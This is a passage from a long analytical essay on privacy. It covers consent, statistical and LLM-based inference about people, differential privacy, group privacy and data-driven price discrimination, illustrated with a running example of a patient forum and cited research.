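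Here $O_{b \to h}$ means that the broker has a duty towards Heron, $E_b$ that the broker sees to something, and $\neg K_b\, p$ that the broker doesn't know *p*. The formula shows who owes what to whom, but it has no term for a transmission principle. Markovich and colleagues accept that context matters, since someone may be happy to reveal their HIV status on a dating app but not to a hiring agent or an insurer. They set context aside to compare simpler requirements first.

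van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025), in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*, criticise a similar omission among people who build models. Researchers often treat privacy as a mathematical threshold for how much a data set or model may reveal, and van Daalen and colleagues object that this ignores what the project is for. Several hospitals could train a model without exposing any patient's record, for example, and then sell it to an insurer that uses it to turn away people with multiple sclerosis.

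A program that enforced norms on Heron's forum would need someone to specify which recipients and purposes are acceptable. The company currently decides this alone, in terms that members accept before posting.

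## Why consent gives people little control in practice

The company's obvious defence is that the members agreed to those terms. *Notice and consent* is the practice of telling people how an organisation will use their data and treating their agreement as permission. In the United States, silence usually counts as agreement, so people who object have to opt out. In the European Union, an organisation that relies on consent has to get people to opt in.

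A patient's consent can make the difference between treatment and assault. But her "yes" gives permission only if she has the relevant information, understands it and can refuse without undue hardship. *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar standard from medical research to commercial data. It requires that people understand what companies do and believe that companies will let them decide. Belief seems the wrong test of freedom, though, because someone can have a real option without knowing about it, or believe she can delete her data when the delete button doesn't work.

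### Reading and understanding the terms

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the policy of every website she visited. The policies of 75 popular sites ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. The median was 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at a normal speed. At 1,462 sites a year, that comes to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, although the paper's conclusion gives 201 hours. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would still take 154 hours a year.

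The number of sites is the least certain part of this estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts, and used the overlap between weeks to guess the number for a whole year. But even a quarter of the hours they estimated would be 61, more than twice as long as Americans then spent on their federal income tax. The estimate also leaves out the time people would need to compare sites' policies and choose the better one.

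Reading privacy policies wouldn't be enough, because many people don't know how companies collect data or what the law allows. Turow and colleagues gave 2,014 American adults 17 true-or-false statements on these subjects. Most people (71 per cent) knew that a website can record their behaviour even if they don't register, but only 52 per cent knew that a company can tell when someone has opened its email. According to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, nobody got all 17 right, and 77 per cent got nine or fewer, when guessing every time would typically give eight or nine.

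People can validly consent without knowing the answers to some of the quiz questions, just as patients validly consent to surgery without knowing much anatomy. But *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reported an earlier survey that found a more basic misunderstanding of what people were agreeing to. Of the American internet users surveyed, 65 per cent did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission.

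People also sign many other contracts, such as car rental agreements, usually without reading them. These contracts are still accepted as legitimate because drivers have a fair idea of what they contain and courts can refuse to enforce outrageous surprises. Most of the justification therefore comes from limits on what the terms may say, and little from the signature. A company that defends its data practices by this comparison has to show that the practices are reasonable, which it can't do by pointing to a ticked box.

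### Whether people can refuse

Khawaja (2024), in *Push Back Harder*, argues that organisations collect personal data mainly where people need something, such as health care, education, work, housing or insurance. In his view, a powerful organisation exploits a weaker person's need by demanding data in return, and the consent it gets is neither informed nor free. The philosopher Firmin DeBrabander, whom Khawaja criticises on other matters, agrees with him here. In *Life After Privacy* (2024), DeBrabander says that people who want to take part in society have little choice but to consent, "which means it is no consent at all".

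But having little choice does not by itself make consent invalid. A man with a burst appendix has little choice but to accept an operation, and his consent is still valid. It seems to matter more whether the organisation adds a demand unrelated to what the person needs. A hospital that refused to treat a patient unless she let it sell her medical record would be using her illness to obtain something else. Similarly, under the GDPR, authorities judging whether consent was free must consider whether a company made its service conditional on data use that the service doesn't require.

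Heron's case is somewhere in between. Nobody needs a patients' forum to survive, and she could have closed the page. But if every forum for her illness sells posts, her only alternative is not to talk to other patients. The company could easily give her a real option by letting her join and refuse the sale of her posts.

### Controls, starting points and defaults

Companies often respond to such complaints by offering more settings. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, ran three experiments on what people do when they feel more in control. In the first, 132 students filled in a survey for a supposed campus networking site. The researchers told about half of them that the site would publish their profiles, and the others that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. Students in the second group were less likely to have their answers published,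 but had less control over whether that happened. They answered 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 per cent in the first group. In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 200 students that faculty members would also see the profiles. This made students less willing to answer, but the effect was smaller when publication was certain.

A dislike of uncertainty could also explain these results, because the lottery changed how predictable publication was as well as who controlled it. In the third experiment, which avoids this problem, researchers asked 134 students ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, for publication in a research bulletin. Some students read that answering a question would count as permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box before the researchers could publish anything. Nobody had to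 answer, so both groups could keep an answer out of the bulletin. Yet students with a box allowed the researchers to publish more, and those with a separate box for each question allowed the most. When the researchers also asked one group for permission to publish their age, gender and country of birth, everyone agreed, although these details make a person much easier to identify.

Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over releasing information distracts people from how little control they have over what others do with it later. Heron could make the same mistake if her forum's settings page lets her choose which members can see a post but doesn't mention brokers. The experiments, as the researchers acknowledge, don't prove that anyone disclosed too much, and the participants were all students. But a choice is a poor safeguard if it affects how much people disclose without affecting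 the risk.

In *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010) found that the value people place on privacy changes with the order in which they see different offers and with what they already have. In the best-known experiment from this project, the researchers gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that didn't, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card switched. Everyone had the same two options, so we can't infer from either figure what privacy is really worth to people.

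Whoever designs a consent form has a lot of influence over the answers. Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested cookie banners in a small field experiment with 40 participants, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. If moving a button can change the answers of a fifth of users, those answers are weak evidence of what the users want. Clear notices don't solve the problem, because simple framing or misdirection can cancel their effect, as Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte warn in *Gone in 15 Seconds* (2013).

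### The privacy paradox

People tell pollsters they worry about privacy and then give up their data for small discounts. Researchers call this the *privacy paradox*, and many marketers infer that people don't really care. DeBrabander reached a similar view in the classroom. After Snowden's disclosures, he gave his students a scathing lecture about surveillance and was shocked that they were happy to share information in return for digital conveniences. He thinks most people know companies are watching them and that many share because they like what they get, though he accepts that others share out of fatalism.

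There may be no paradox if people judge each flow of information separately. Solove argues that a general attitude to privacy doesn't commit anyone to a particular choice in a particular shop. A customer can let a supermarket record what she eats and still object if her insurer finds out. Martin and Nissenbaum's vignette survey supports this, because people's judgements depended heavily on who received the information and why.

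The 2015 survey by Turow and colleagues suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They asked 1,506 American internet users about three exchanges of data for some benefit, and only about 4 per cent considered all three acceptable. Yet 43 per cent said they would let their supermarket collect information about their purchases in return for discounts. Of those who would, 40 per cent did not accept that a shop may build a picture of them to improve its service. The two exchanges are very similar, so these people don't seem to apply different norms to different flows of information.

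Turow and colleagues think many of them are resigned. They don't want to lose control over their information, but they believe they already have. More than half of the whole sample fitted this description, as did 57 per cent of those who would take the supermarket's deal. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

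The survey found that resignation is common, but it found no statistical link between being resigned and accepting the discounts. Accepting a deal is also poor evidence of approving of it, since even on a generous definition only 32 per cent of those who took the supermarket's offer supported such exchanges in general. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which is a reason to doubt that education will make consent work.

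Each explanation is probably true of some people. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, reviewing research on privacy behaviour, add that people are often uncertain about their own preferences, and that companies and governments can manipulate how concerned they feel. Someone who doesn't care about her shopping data may have little to complain about when a supermarket sells it. But she clicks the same button as a customer who has given up, so the supermarket can't tell them apart from their clicks.

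### Whether anyone could manage their own privacy

Better notices and fairer consent buttons would remove some of these faults, but they wouldn't answer Solove's main objection. He uses the term *privacy self-management* for the tasks the law assigns to individuals, such as reading notices, giving or refusing consent and asking for corrections. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, he argues that people can't do these tasks for the thousands of companies that hold their data, even if each task is sensible on its own.

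Solove thinks people lack both the time and the expertise to judge the risks. To assess an automated decision, they would have to understand the algorithm and examine the data that trained it, which includes information about millions of others. Individual rights also do little to change the larger system. Under US law, people can correct mistakes in their credit records, but they have no say in how a credit bureau turns a correct record into a score. Solove calls this a "façade of empowerment", because the law gives people an impossible amount of work and others then blame them for not caring when they don't do it. He wants the law to impose duties on organisations directly and rely much less on individuals.

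Some people think consent can be made to work by teaching children how companies use data, or by putting a short standard label on each app, like the nutrition label on food. Apple and Google have both introduced such labels. Turow and colleagues report that the *Washington Post* checked some of Apple's in 2021 and found inaccurate claims. Turow and colleagues also doubt that any short label could describe companies' complicated data practices.

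Apple's tracking prompt is a better example for the defenders of choice. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, using a standard box with a button for refusing. Early counts by analytics firms suggested that most people refused. Meta, the owner of Facebook, told investors in 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. These measures are rough, but a choice that costs an advertising company that much is a real one. The refusals are also evidence against the view that people don't care about being tracked, at least when refusing is free and takes one tap.

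The prompt works because it has features that most consent forms lack. The question is short and comes up when it matters, and the app can't treat silence as permission. Apple also forbids apps to withhold their functions from people who refuse, and it controls the phone well enough to block the main identifier used for tracking. The individual has to make only the last and easiest decision. Solove could therefore treat the prompt as an example of the duties he recommends, although a company imposed them instead of a legislature. The prompt covers only tracking across companies, so it wouldn't stop the forum company from selling what Heron typed into its own app.

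### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbots raise the same problem, and people reveal a great deal to them. Heron might ask one about her hands before she asks other patients. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to use conversations to train their models by default.

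Anthropic had been the exception, training on conversations only if users opted in, but it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. Amazon is the least certain case, because its written policies didn't mention training on chats. King and colleagues relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot saying the company might keep conversations and use them to improve its services, including AI models. Microsoft and OpenAI offered ways to opt out, but Meta gave users no clear way to do so.

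Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. The companies can evidently run a service on those terms, so they can't claim that a chatbot needs to train on conversations in order to answer. They have to defend the practice on the grounds that the data improve future models. OpenAI labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about switching it off. That reading may be harsh, but the label mentions only the benefit.

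Several other findings matter for consent:

- **Retention.** Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Anthropic kept them for thirty days if a user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise.
- **Human readers.** Google and OpenAI said that people might review chats to improve the models. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they regularly saw information that identified users.
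- **Teenagers.** Google said it would train on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. Meta and OpenAI admitted users from the age of 13 without saying that they treated their chats differently.
- **Identifying details.** Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training.

The researchers often had to look beyond the main privacy policy to learn any of this. For OpenAI alone, they read six documents. If piecing the terms together was hard for a team of specialists, ordinary users can't be expected to do it.

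Privacy policies are imperfect evidence of what companies do. King and colleagues assumed that a company that says it "may" train on some data does so unless it says otherwise, and a developer may remove more personal data than its policy mentions. But someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about an illness doesn't know about unpublished safeguards either, so she can base her consent only on what the company tells her.

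A chatbot can also influence how much its users disclose after they have consented. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that people who treat a chatbot like a companion may tell it more than they would tell a less human-like system, and that companies may design it to encourage such trust. A user might accept the terms when she wants help with a spreadsheet, and months later be describing her marriage. The same terms still apply, but she would have had much more reason to read them if they had appeared at that point. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training and delete after a short time, but users have to think of this option before they start typing.

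### Obfuscation and the duty to protect oneself

People who can't refuse data collection can still make the data less useful. In *Obfuscation* (2015), the media scholar Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum discuss adding misleading or ambiguous information to interfere with surveillance. Shoppers swap loyalty cards, for instance, so that each card records purchases by several households. Nissenbaum also helped create TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random queries to search engines to hide the user's real ones.

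Brunton and Nissenbaum present obfuscation as a method for people who have little power and can't opt out. They take seriously the moral objections that it involves deception, uses up other people's resources, and can spoil data that serve a good purpose. The deception seems fairly easy to excuse when a company has given someone no honest way to refuse. Spoiling useful data is a bigger problem in Heron's case. If she invents symptoms to confuse the broker, she also misleads patients who are deciding what to do about their own. She could lie about her birthday without misleading them, but the broker is probably less interested in that. People who use obfuscation and the companies trying to detect it also keep adapting to each other, and a company with years of real queries has a good chance of recognising the fake ones.

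The legal philosopher Anita Allen has argued that people have a moral duty to protect their own privacy, as well as a right that others respect it. The duty rests partly on self-respect, since someone who tells everyone everything may damage her dignity and limit what she can do later. Her disclosures can also harm others, because they often reveal something about her relatives. People plausibly owe themselves some care of this kind. A teenager who posts a friend's secret wrongs the friend, and if he posts his own, he may at least be careless about his future self.

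The duty looks unfair, though, as a general response to data holders. Nobody can have a duty to do what Solove shows is impossible, and telling people they should have protected themselves invites Khawaja's complaint against DeBrabander, that he blames the victims. Allen partly accepts this worry. In *Protecting One's Own Privacy in a Big Data Economy* (2016), she asks whether large-scale data collection makes the duty implausible, and suggests it might be more practical to think of it as a duty to join collective efforts for stronger protection by businesses and governments. DeBrabander also puts his hope in organised groups. Heron can't check what thousands of companies do with her data, but she and the other patients could together demand that one company stop selling their posts.

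## Why other people's data can reveal facts about you

Suppose the patients succeed and the forum company stops selling posts. The data broker loses one source, but it can still estimate who has multiple sclerosis from what people buy, as long as some patients have revealed both their diagnosis and their purchases. Heron doesn't have to be one of them. *Inference* means deriving a fact about a person from other data, including data about other people. Inference would be a problem even if everyone read every privacy policy and could freely refuse to share their data, because each person can refuse only for themselves.

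### A rule learned from volunteers

In an invented example, a supermarket runs a health study, and 10,000 customers agree to reveal their diagnoses. Two per cent of them have a certain condition. A particular pattern of purchases appears in 60 per cent of those who have it and in 3 per cent of those who don't.

| | Show the pattern | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 120 | 80 | 200 |
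| Don't have it | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All volunteers | 414 | 9,586 | 10,000 |

Of the 414 volunteers who show the pattern, 120 have the condition, which is about 29 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.02}{0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.98} \approx 0.29$$

The supermarket can apply this rule to a million customers who never joined the study, as long as they resemble the volunteers. If one of them shows the pattern, the supermarket's estimate of the chance that she has the condition rises from 2 to 29 per cent, even though she has disclosed only her groceries.

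The rule would pick out about 41,400 of those customers, of whom 29,400 would be healthy. These errors hardly matter if the supermarket only sends a leaflet, but they matter a great deal if an insurer raises the premiums of everyone picked out. A second pattern can make the estimate much more accurate. If it is as informative as the first and occurs independently of it, both among people with the condition and among people without it, someone who shows both patterns has about an 89 per cent chance of having the condition.

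A few people's willingness to disclose something can expose everyone who shares their more visible traits. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), an article in Communications of the ACM. Target, for example, learned to predict pregnancy from the purchases of the few customers who had used its baby shower registry. Other people gain less by refusing to disclose as the group that consents becomes more representative.

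"Tyranny" is a slightly unfair word for what the minority does. The women on the registry wanted presents, and Target decided to look for other customers like them. Refusals also have some effect when the people who refuse are unusual. If customers with something to hide avoid the study and shop differently, the rule will work badly for them, but the supermarket's mistakes may then harm them instead.

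Barocas and Nissenbaum make a similar argument about anonymity. A company that can't match medical files to names may still be able to infer a person's illnesses from traits it can observe. It can also decide what to offer a customer whom it knows only by a number. In medical research, they point out, a board judges whether a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form. A company's data practices usually go through no such review, so the customer's agreement is the only safeguard.

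### Ties, similarities and differences

The supermarket relies on similarity, but there are other ways to learn about one person from another. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) sorts them by whether the observer relies on people's social ties, similarities or differences. Natalie Ram's review of the article for Jotwell describes the mechanisms in more detail.

A friend can expose people by repeating what they said, and a police officer's body camera can record bystanders. Police also routinely identify unknown suspects by searching consumer genetics databases for their distant relatives, whom the suspects may never have heard of.

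Insurance is the standard example of inference from similarity. Barocas and Levy note that it conflicts with the intuition that people deserve to be judged as individuals, but they also think nobody can avoid generalisations altogether. People complain both when the categories are too coarse and when they are too fine, so an insurer that collected more data to answer the first complaint would make the second one worse.

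Inferences from how a person differs from others are the hardest to guard against, because an individual can't do much about the comparison. If most drivers let their insurer track them, the few who refuse start to look like bad drivers. The NSA treated encryption as a reason to keep a message. Someone who tries to hide in these circumstances stands out more, so Barocas and Levy conclude that the best protection is to restrict mass collection.

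One could blame people whose disclosures reveal facts about others. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts this online. Carl is furious. He took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result was about Peter too.

Munch and Mainz leave the twins' quarrel unsettled but deny that it generalises. They argue that a duty has to depend on facts people can find out, and we rarely know what a listener can infer from what we say. In another example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, carefully leaving out anything medical. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical journals and works out a good deal about the brother's health. It would be unfair to say that Miles wronged his brother. Genes are a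 special case because everyone knows that relatives share them.

This is a good defence of the volunteers, but not of the supermarket. Munch and Mainz accept that database owners have a duty to reduce the risk that others will identify people in an anonymised data set, because the owners can find out about that risk. A company that builds a model to find people with a particular condition is in an even better position to know what its data reveal.

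### Whether an inference can violate a right

Even if the volunteers do nothing wrong, the supermarket might wrong the other customers by drawing conclusions about them. The main reason to think so is that it could have learned the same facts by spying. If it used Thomson's X-ray device to look into a customer's bathroom cabinet, it would violate her right to privacy, and it seems odd that it would be allowed to learn about the same illness from her groceries. Munch argues in his dissertation that many explanations of what is wrong with privacy violations apply equally to statistical inference. He points out that this argument is conditional, so someone who is sure that inference is harmless could use it to reject those explanations instead.

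Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* begins with Radar, a web app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. Users could have it watch for signs of emotional distress in the public Twitter posts of everyone they followed. Most of the people who chose to publish those posts had presumably not chosen to publish a judgement about their mental health. Rumbold and Wilson hold that people waive their right to privacy only over what they intend to make public. The example of Annabel, the DNA donor, was originally theirs. In their version, she posts her genetic code online under her own name, and a researcher deduces that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers.

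Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues instead that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He calls this the "Inference Principle". In one example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones would rather Tim didn't know how he votes, but it is hard to find a step at which Tim did anything wrong. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just distribution through just steps.

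Mainz also argues that the alternative demands too much. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Sherlock Holmes, meeting Annabel at a party, would infringe her right merely by trying to deduce her condition from her stories. Mainz replies that, by the same reasoning, if Tim already knew about the correlation and knew he couldn't help applying it, he ought to put his fingers in his ears when Jones started talking about the truck, and might even have to avoid taking a logic course.

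These examples are convincing about neighbours, who often can't help drawing conclusions. But a supermarket has to gather data, pay analysts and run a model to draw its conclusions, so it can easily choose not to. A duty to refrain would cost it some profit, but wouldn't require anyone to control their thoughts.

The Inference Principle also applies only to information obtained legitimately, which excludes more than it may seem to. Mainz discusses a man who tells a doctor that he is on dialysis without realising that this reveals kidney failure. Mainz says that if the doctor had asked about the dialysis in order to draw a conclusion he knew the man didn't foresee and wouldn't want, we might regard the information as obtained by deception. Some loyalty cards collect information in much the same way. Mainz also concedes that companies may have acquired much of their data illegitimately, in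 which case his principle doesn't cover what they infer from it.

Mainz's later paper with Munch creates a further difficulty, because it concludes that people who share information don't thereby waive any rights they may have against inferences, while the 2022 paper holds that they do. Mainz can still defend the Inference Principle by saying that people never had such rights, but then Jones's chattiness about his truck no longer explains why Tim may draw his conclusion.

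Making an inference is different from acting on it. Annabel's researcher did both, and the call to the newspapers seems much worse than the deduction. Skopek, in *Untangling Privacy*, draws a related distinction between a loss of privacy, which depends on the outcome, and a violation of privacy, which depends on how that outcome came about. On this view the supermarket's customers may lose privacy without suffering a violation, and Skopek denies that the key problems with data mining are about privacy. Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *Its Not Privacy Its Not Fair*, similarly treat the harms of classification as a matter of fairness. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, reconnects privacy with fairness by modelling privacy violations on discrimination. She argues that knowing something about a person can be wrongful because the belief rests on an illicit reason.

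The strongest reason to look beyond privacy is the harm to the 29,400 healthy customers. They don't have the condition, so the supermarket hasn't uncovered an illness, but an insurer that used the rule would still charge them more. If inference were objectionable only because it uncovers hidden truths, most of the people it harms in this example would have no grounds for complaint.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, by Wachter and Mittelstadt, proposes a legal remedy that covers them. It applies to inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify, such as predictions and opinions. The company would have to justify such an inference in advance, beginning with why the data are relevant to it (Wachter and Mittelstadt, Oxford Law Blogs, 2018). This seems more promising than a ban on inference, because a company has to defend the prediction whether or not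 it turns out to be true. It would still leave open how good the defence must be. The supermarket, for example, could truthfully say that people who show the pattern are more than fourteen times as likely as the average customer to have the condition.

American law is further from such a right. Plaintiffs have to show a concrete injury, but *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that inferences can affect people's lives without a clear moment of injury. Recent federal proposals cover inferred data, but according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, they still concern identifiable pieces of information, and users can't correct or delete a company's ability to produce new inferences.

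### What differential privacy guarantees

Statistics can also expose the volunteers themselves. Suppose the supermarket reports that 120 volunteers have the condition and show the pattern. One woman then withdraws, and the next day it reports 119. Anyone who knows she withdrew now knows she has the condition.

The US Census Bureau faced a more elaborate version of this problem when it found that it could reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. Critics replied that census data aren't very sensitive, that an attacker couldn't tell which reconstructed records were right, and that most organisations publish far fewer statistics. According to the blog Ted is writing things, later research has shown that these reassurances were too optimistic.

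*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on whether any one person's record was included. Let $M$ be a computation that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

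A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.105. Suppose a woman fears that the published study will lead an insurer to reject her. If the chance of rejection is 10 per cent when she stays out of the study, it is at most about 11 per cent when she joins, whatever else the insurer knows. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit would be about 27 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is about 148, so the limit would exceed 100 per cent and there is no guarantee against rejection.

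The supermarket could achieve this for a single count by adding random noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard method changes the count by about ten on average, so the reported count might be 113 or 128 instead of 120. This hides the difference between 120 and 119, so nobody can work out the diagnosis of the woman who withdrew.

However, the rule about purchases barely changes. If the supermarket used 110 or 130 instead of 120, with the other figures unchanged, it would estimate the probability of the condition at 27 or 31 per cent instead of 29. The method is meant to allow this, since researchers use differential privacy to learn about populations without exposing participants. It limits the effect of taking part, so a customer who stayed out of the study already has all the protection it offers, but the supermarket can still apply the rule to her.

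Differential privacy does help with some dependencies based on social ties. If Peter is in a study and Carl isn't, the results can't reveal much about Carl through Peter's record, because they hardly depend on that record. It can't give the same protection against inferences from similarity, which draw on thousands of records at once. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) starts from the premise that privacy harms will increasingly take the form of predictions, and proposes assessing a data release by what algorithms could then predict about people. Such a test addresses the customer's problem more directly, but someone still has to decide which predictions are acceptable.

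### Whether groups have privacy

If protecting each record leaves the group exposed, perhaps the group itself has a claim to privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who co-edited the volume *Group Privacy* (2017), has argued for taking this possibility seriously. He compares most people to sardines. A sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the whole shoal, so the shoal needs protection. As Munch and Mainz summarise this view, a group can have privacy, and even a right to it, that is not simply the sum of its members' privacy.

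Michele Loi and Markus Christen distinguish two possible meanings of "group privacy". One concerns confidential information that members share among themselves and keep from outsiders. The other concerns inferences about everyone who has a certain feature or combination of features.

Heron's forum has a plausible claim to the first. Its members know they belong to it, they follow norms about what they share outside it, and one member's leak can harm them all. A membership rule or a vote among patients could settle who speaks for the forum.

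The second is much harder to turn into a right. The customers who show the supermarket's pattern have never met and don't know that they form a group, and the group changes whenever the analysts adjust the pattern. Ram notes in her Jotwell review that people grouped by features with no social meaning may not feel the solidarity that could restrain such inferences. A general right against inferences about groups would also rule out too much, including the epidemiological finding that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer.

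It seems simpler to say that each customer has a complaint about how the supermarket applies the rule to her, and that customers have to act together because none of them can stop it alone. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that decisions about data should be made collectively, and her argument centers on how data connect people. One can accept this without deciding whether a group of shoppers has rights of its own.

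### What language models can work out from text

The supermarket needed volunteers with known diagnoses and tidy purchase records. Language models have learned from so much human writing that they can often make comparable inferences from ordinary prose, without a separate study for each trait. These inferences can be about people who do not appear in the training data, whereas memorisation means reproducing specific items from that data.

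According to *Beyond PII* (2025), models can infer details such as location, age, income and sex from what people write, and can also infer personal attributes from images. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 system that built profiles of pseudonymous users with a reported accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent.

These averages can hide systematic mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) shows how six leading models misjudge authors' ages when the writing doesn't fit the stereotype for the age, and that the models' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It uses only three texts, too few to show how common such errors are. But it cites a larger test of eleven models, in which accuracy at attributing quotations differed substantially by race and gender. An employer who relies on a model's guesses may therefore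 be wrong most often about people who write in unexpected ways.

Lermen and colleagues themselves measured something more specific, which is how often models can find the real person behind a pseudonym:

- **Hacker News users.** A model with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 users of this technology forum, or 67 per cent, after the researchers had removed names, links and other direct identifiers. About 90 per cent of its guesses were right.
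- **Matching against a large pool.** In a separate test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they tuned the system so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it still found 45.1 per cent of the matches. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 per cent.
- **Film discussions.** The researchers also split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With 90 per cent of guesses right, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.
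- **Interviewed scientists.** From partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, a model appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and couldn't fully verify them.

The success rates probably overstate the danger to a typical user. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they may never have cared much about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to apply better to real cases. Identifying someone with the web-search method cost between $1 and $4, and the same work could take a human investigator hours.

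Pseudonyms used to protect people mainly because identifying them wasn't worth the trouble. Heron has written about her symptoms, her job and her employer, and each new post gives a model more information it could use to identify her. A broker that bought her posts without her email address could once have cited the Banco Popular ruling to argue that it had no practical way to identify her. That argument is much harder to believe if identifying her costs less than a cup of coffee.

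## How holding data gives power over people

Once a broker has identified Heron, it can sell her name to an insurer, an employer or a drug company. Nothing has happened to her yet, but each buyer could now treat her in ways it couldn't before.

In this section, A has power over B to the extent that A can choose to change what B does, or how B fares, in a way that B can't easily avoid. This is broader than the definition the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl's definition covers a blackmailer but not an insurer that rejects Heron's application, because the rejection makes her worse off without getting her to do anything. A can have power in the broader sense without using it. Republican theorists call this power domination if B has no way to check it.

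The only supermarket in a town can overcharge everybody without knowing anything about them. So to find out how much of a data holder's power comes from data, we have to ask what it could do without the data. Data can plausibly add to a holder's power by improving its bargaining position, letting it sort people, helping it influence them, and making them censor themselves. The evidence for these mechanisms is very uneven.

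### Bargaining with someone who knows your limit

Suppose a shop is the only seller of an item, has no costs, and faces customers whose valuations (the most they would pay) spread evenly from 0 to 100. If it charges everyone the same price $p$, a fraction $1 - p/100$ of them will buy, so per potential customer it earns

$$p\left(1 - \frac{p}{100}\right)$$

If customers' valuations of an item are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shop that has no costs and charges everyone the same price earns the most at a price of 50. Half the customers buy, so the shop earns 25 per customer. The buyers value the item at 75 on average, so they gain an average of 25 each, or 12.5 averaged over all customers. If the shop knew each customer's valuation, it could charge each one exactly that amount. Everyone would buy, the shop would earn an average of 50 per customer, and the customers would gain nothing.

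Less precise data can have the opposite effect on customers:

| What the shop knows about each customer | Shop's profit per head | Customers' gain per head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Whether the valuation is above or below 50 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 39.1 | 10.2 | 49.2 |
| The exact valuation | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A shop that can only tell the upper half from the lower half still charges the upper half 50 but charges the lower half 25. Some people can afford the item for the first time, and nobody pays more than before. Once the shop can distinguish quarters, it charges the top quarter 75, and customers as a group lose. A general result proved in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) implies that customers in this example could end up with anything from nothing to 25 per head, depending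 on how the data divide them. But the shop decides how finely to divide them, and its profit rises with every row of the table, so it has no reason to stop at the division that is best for customers.

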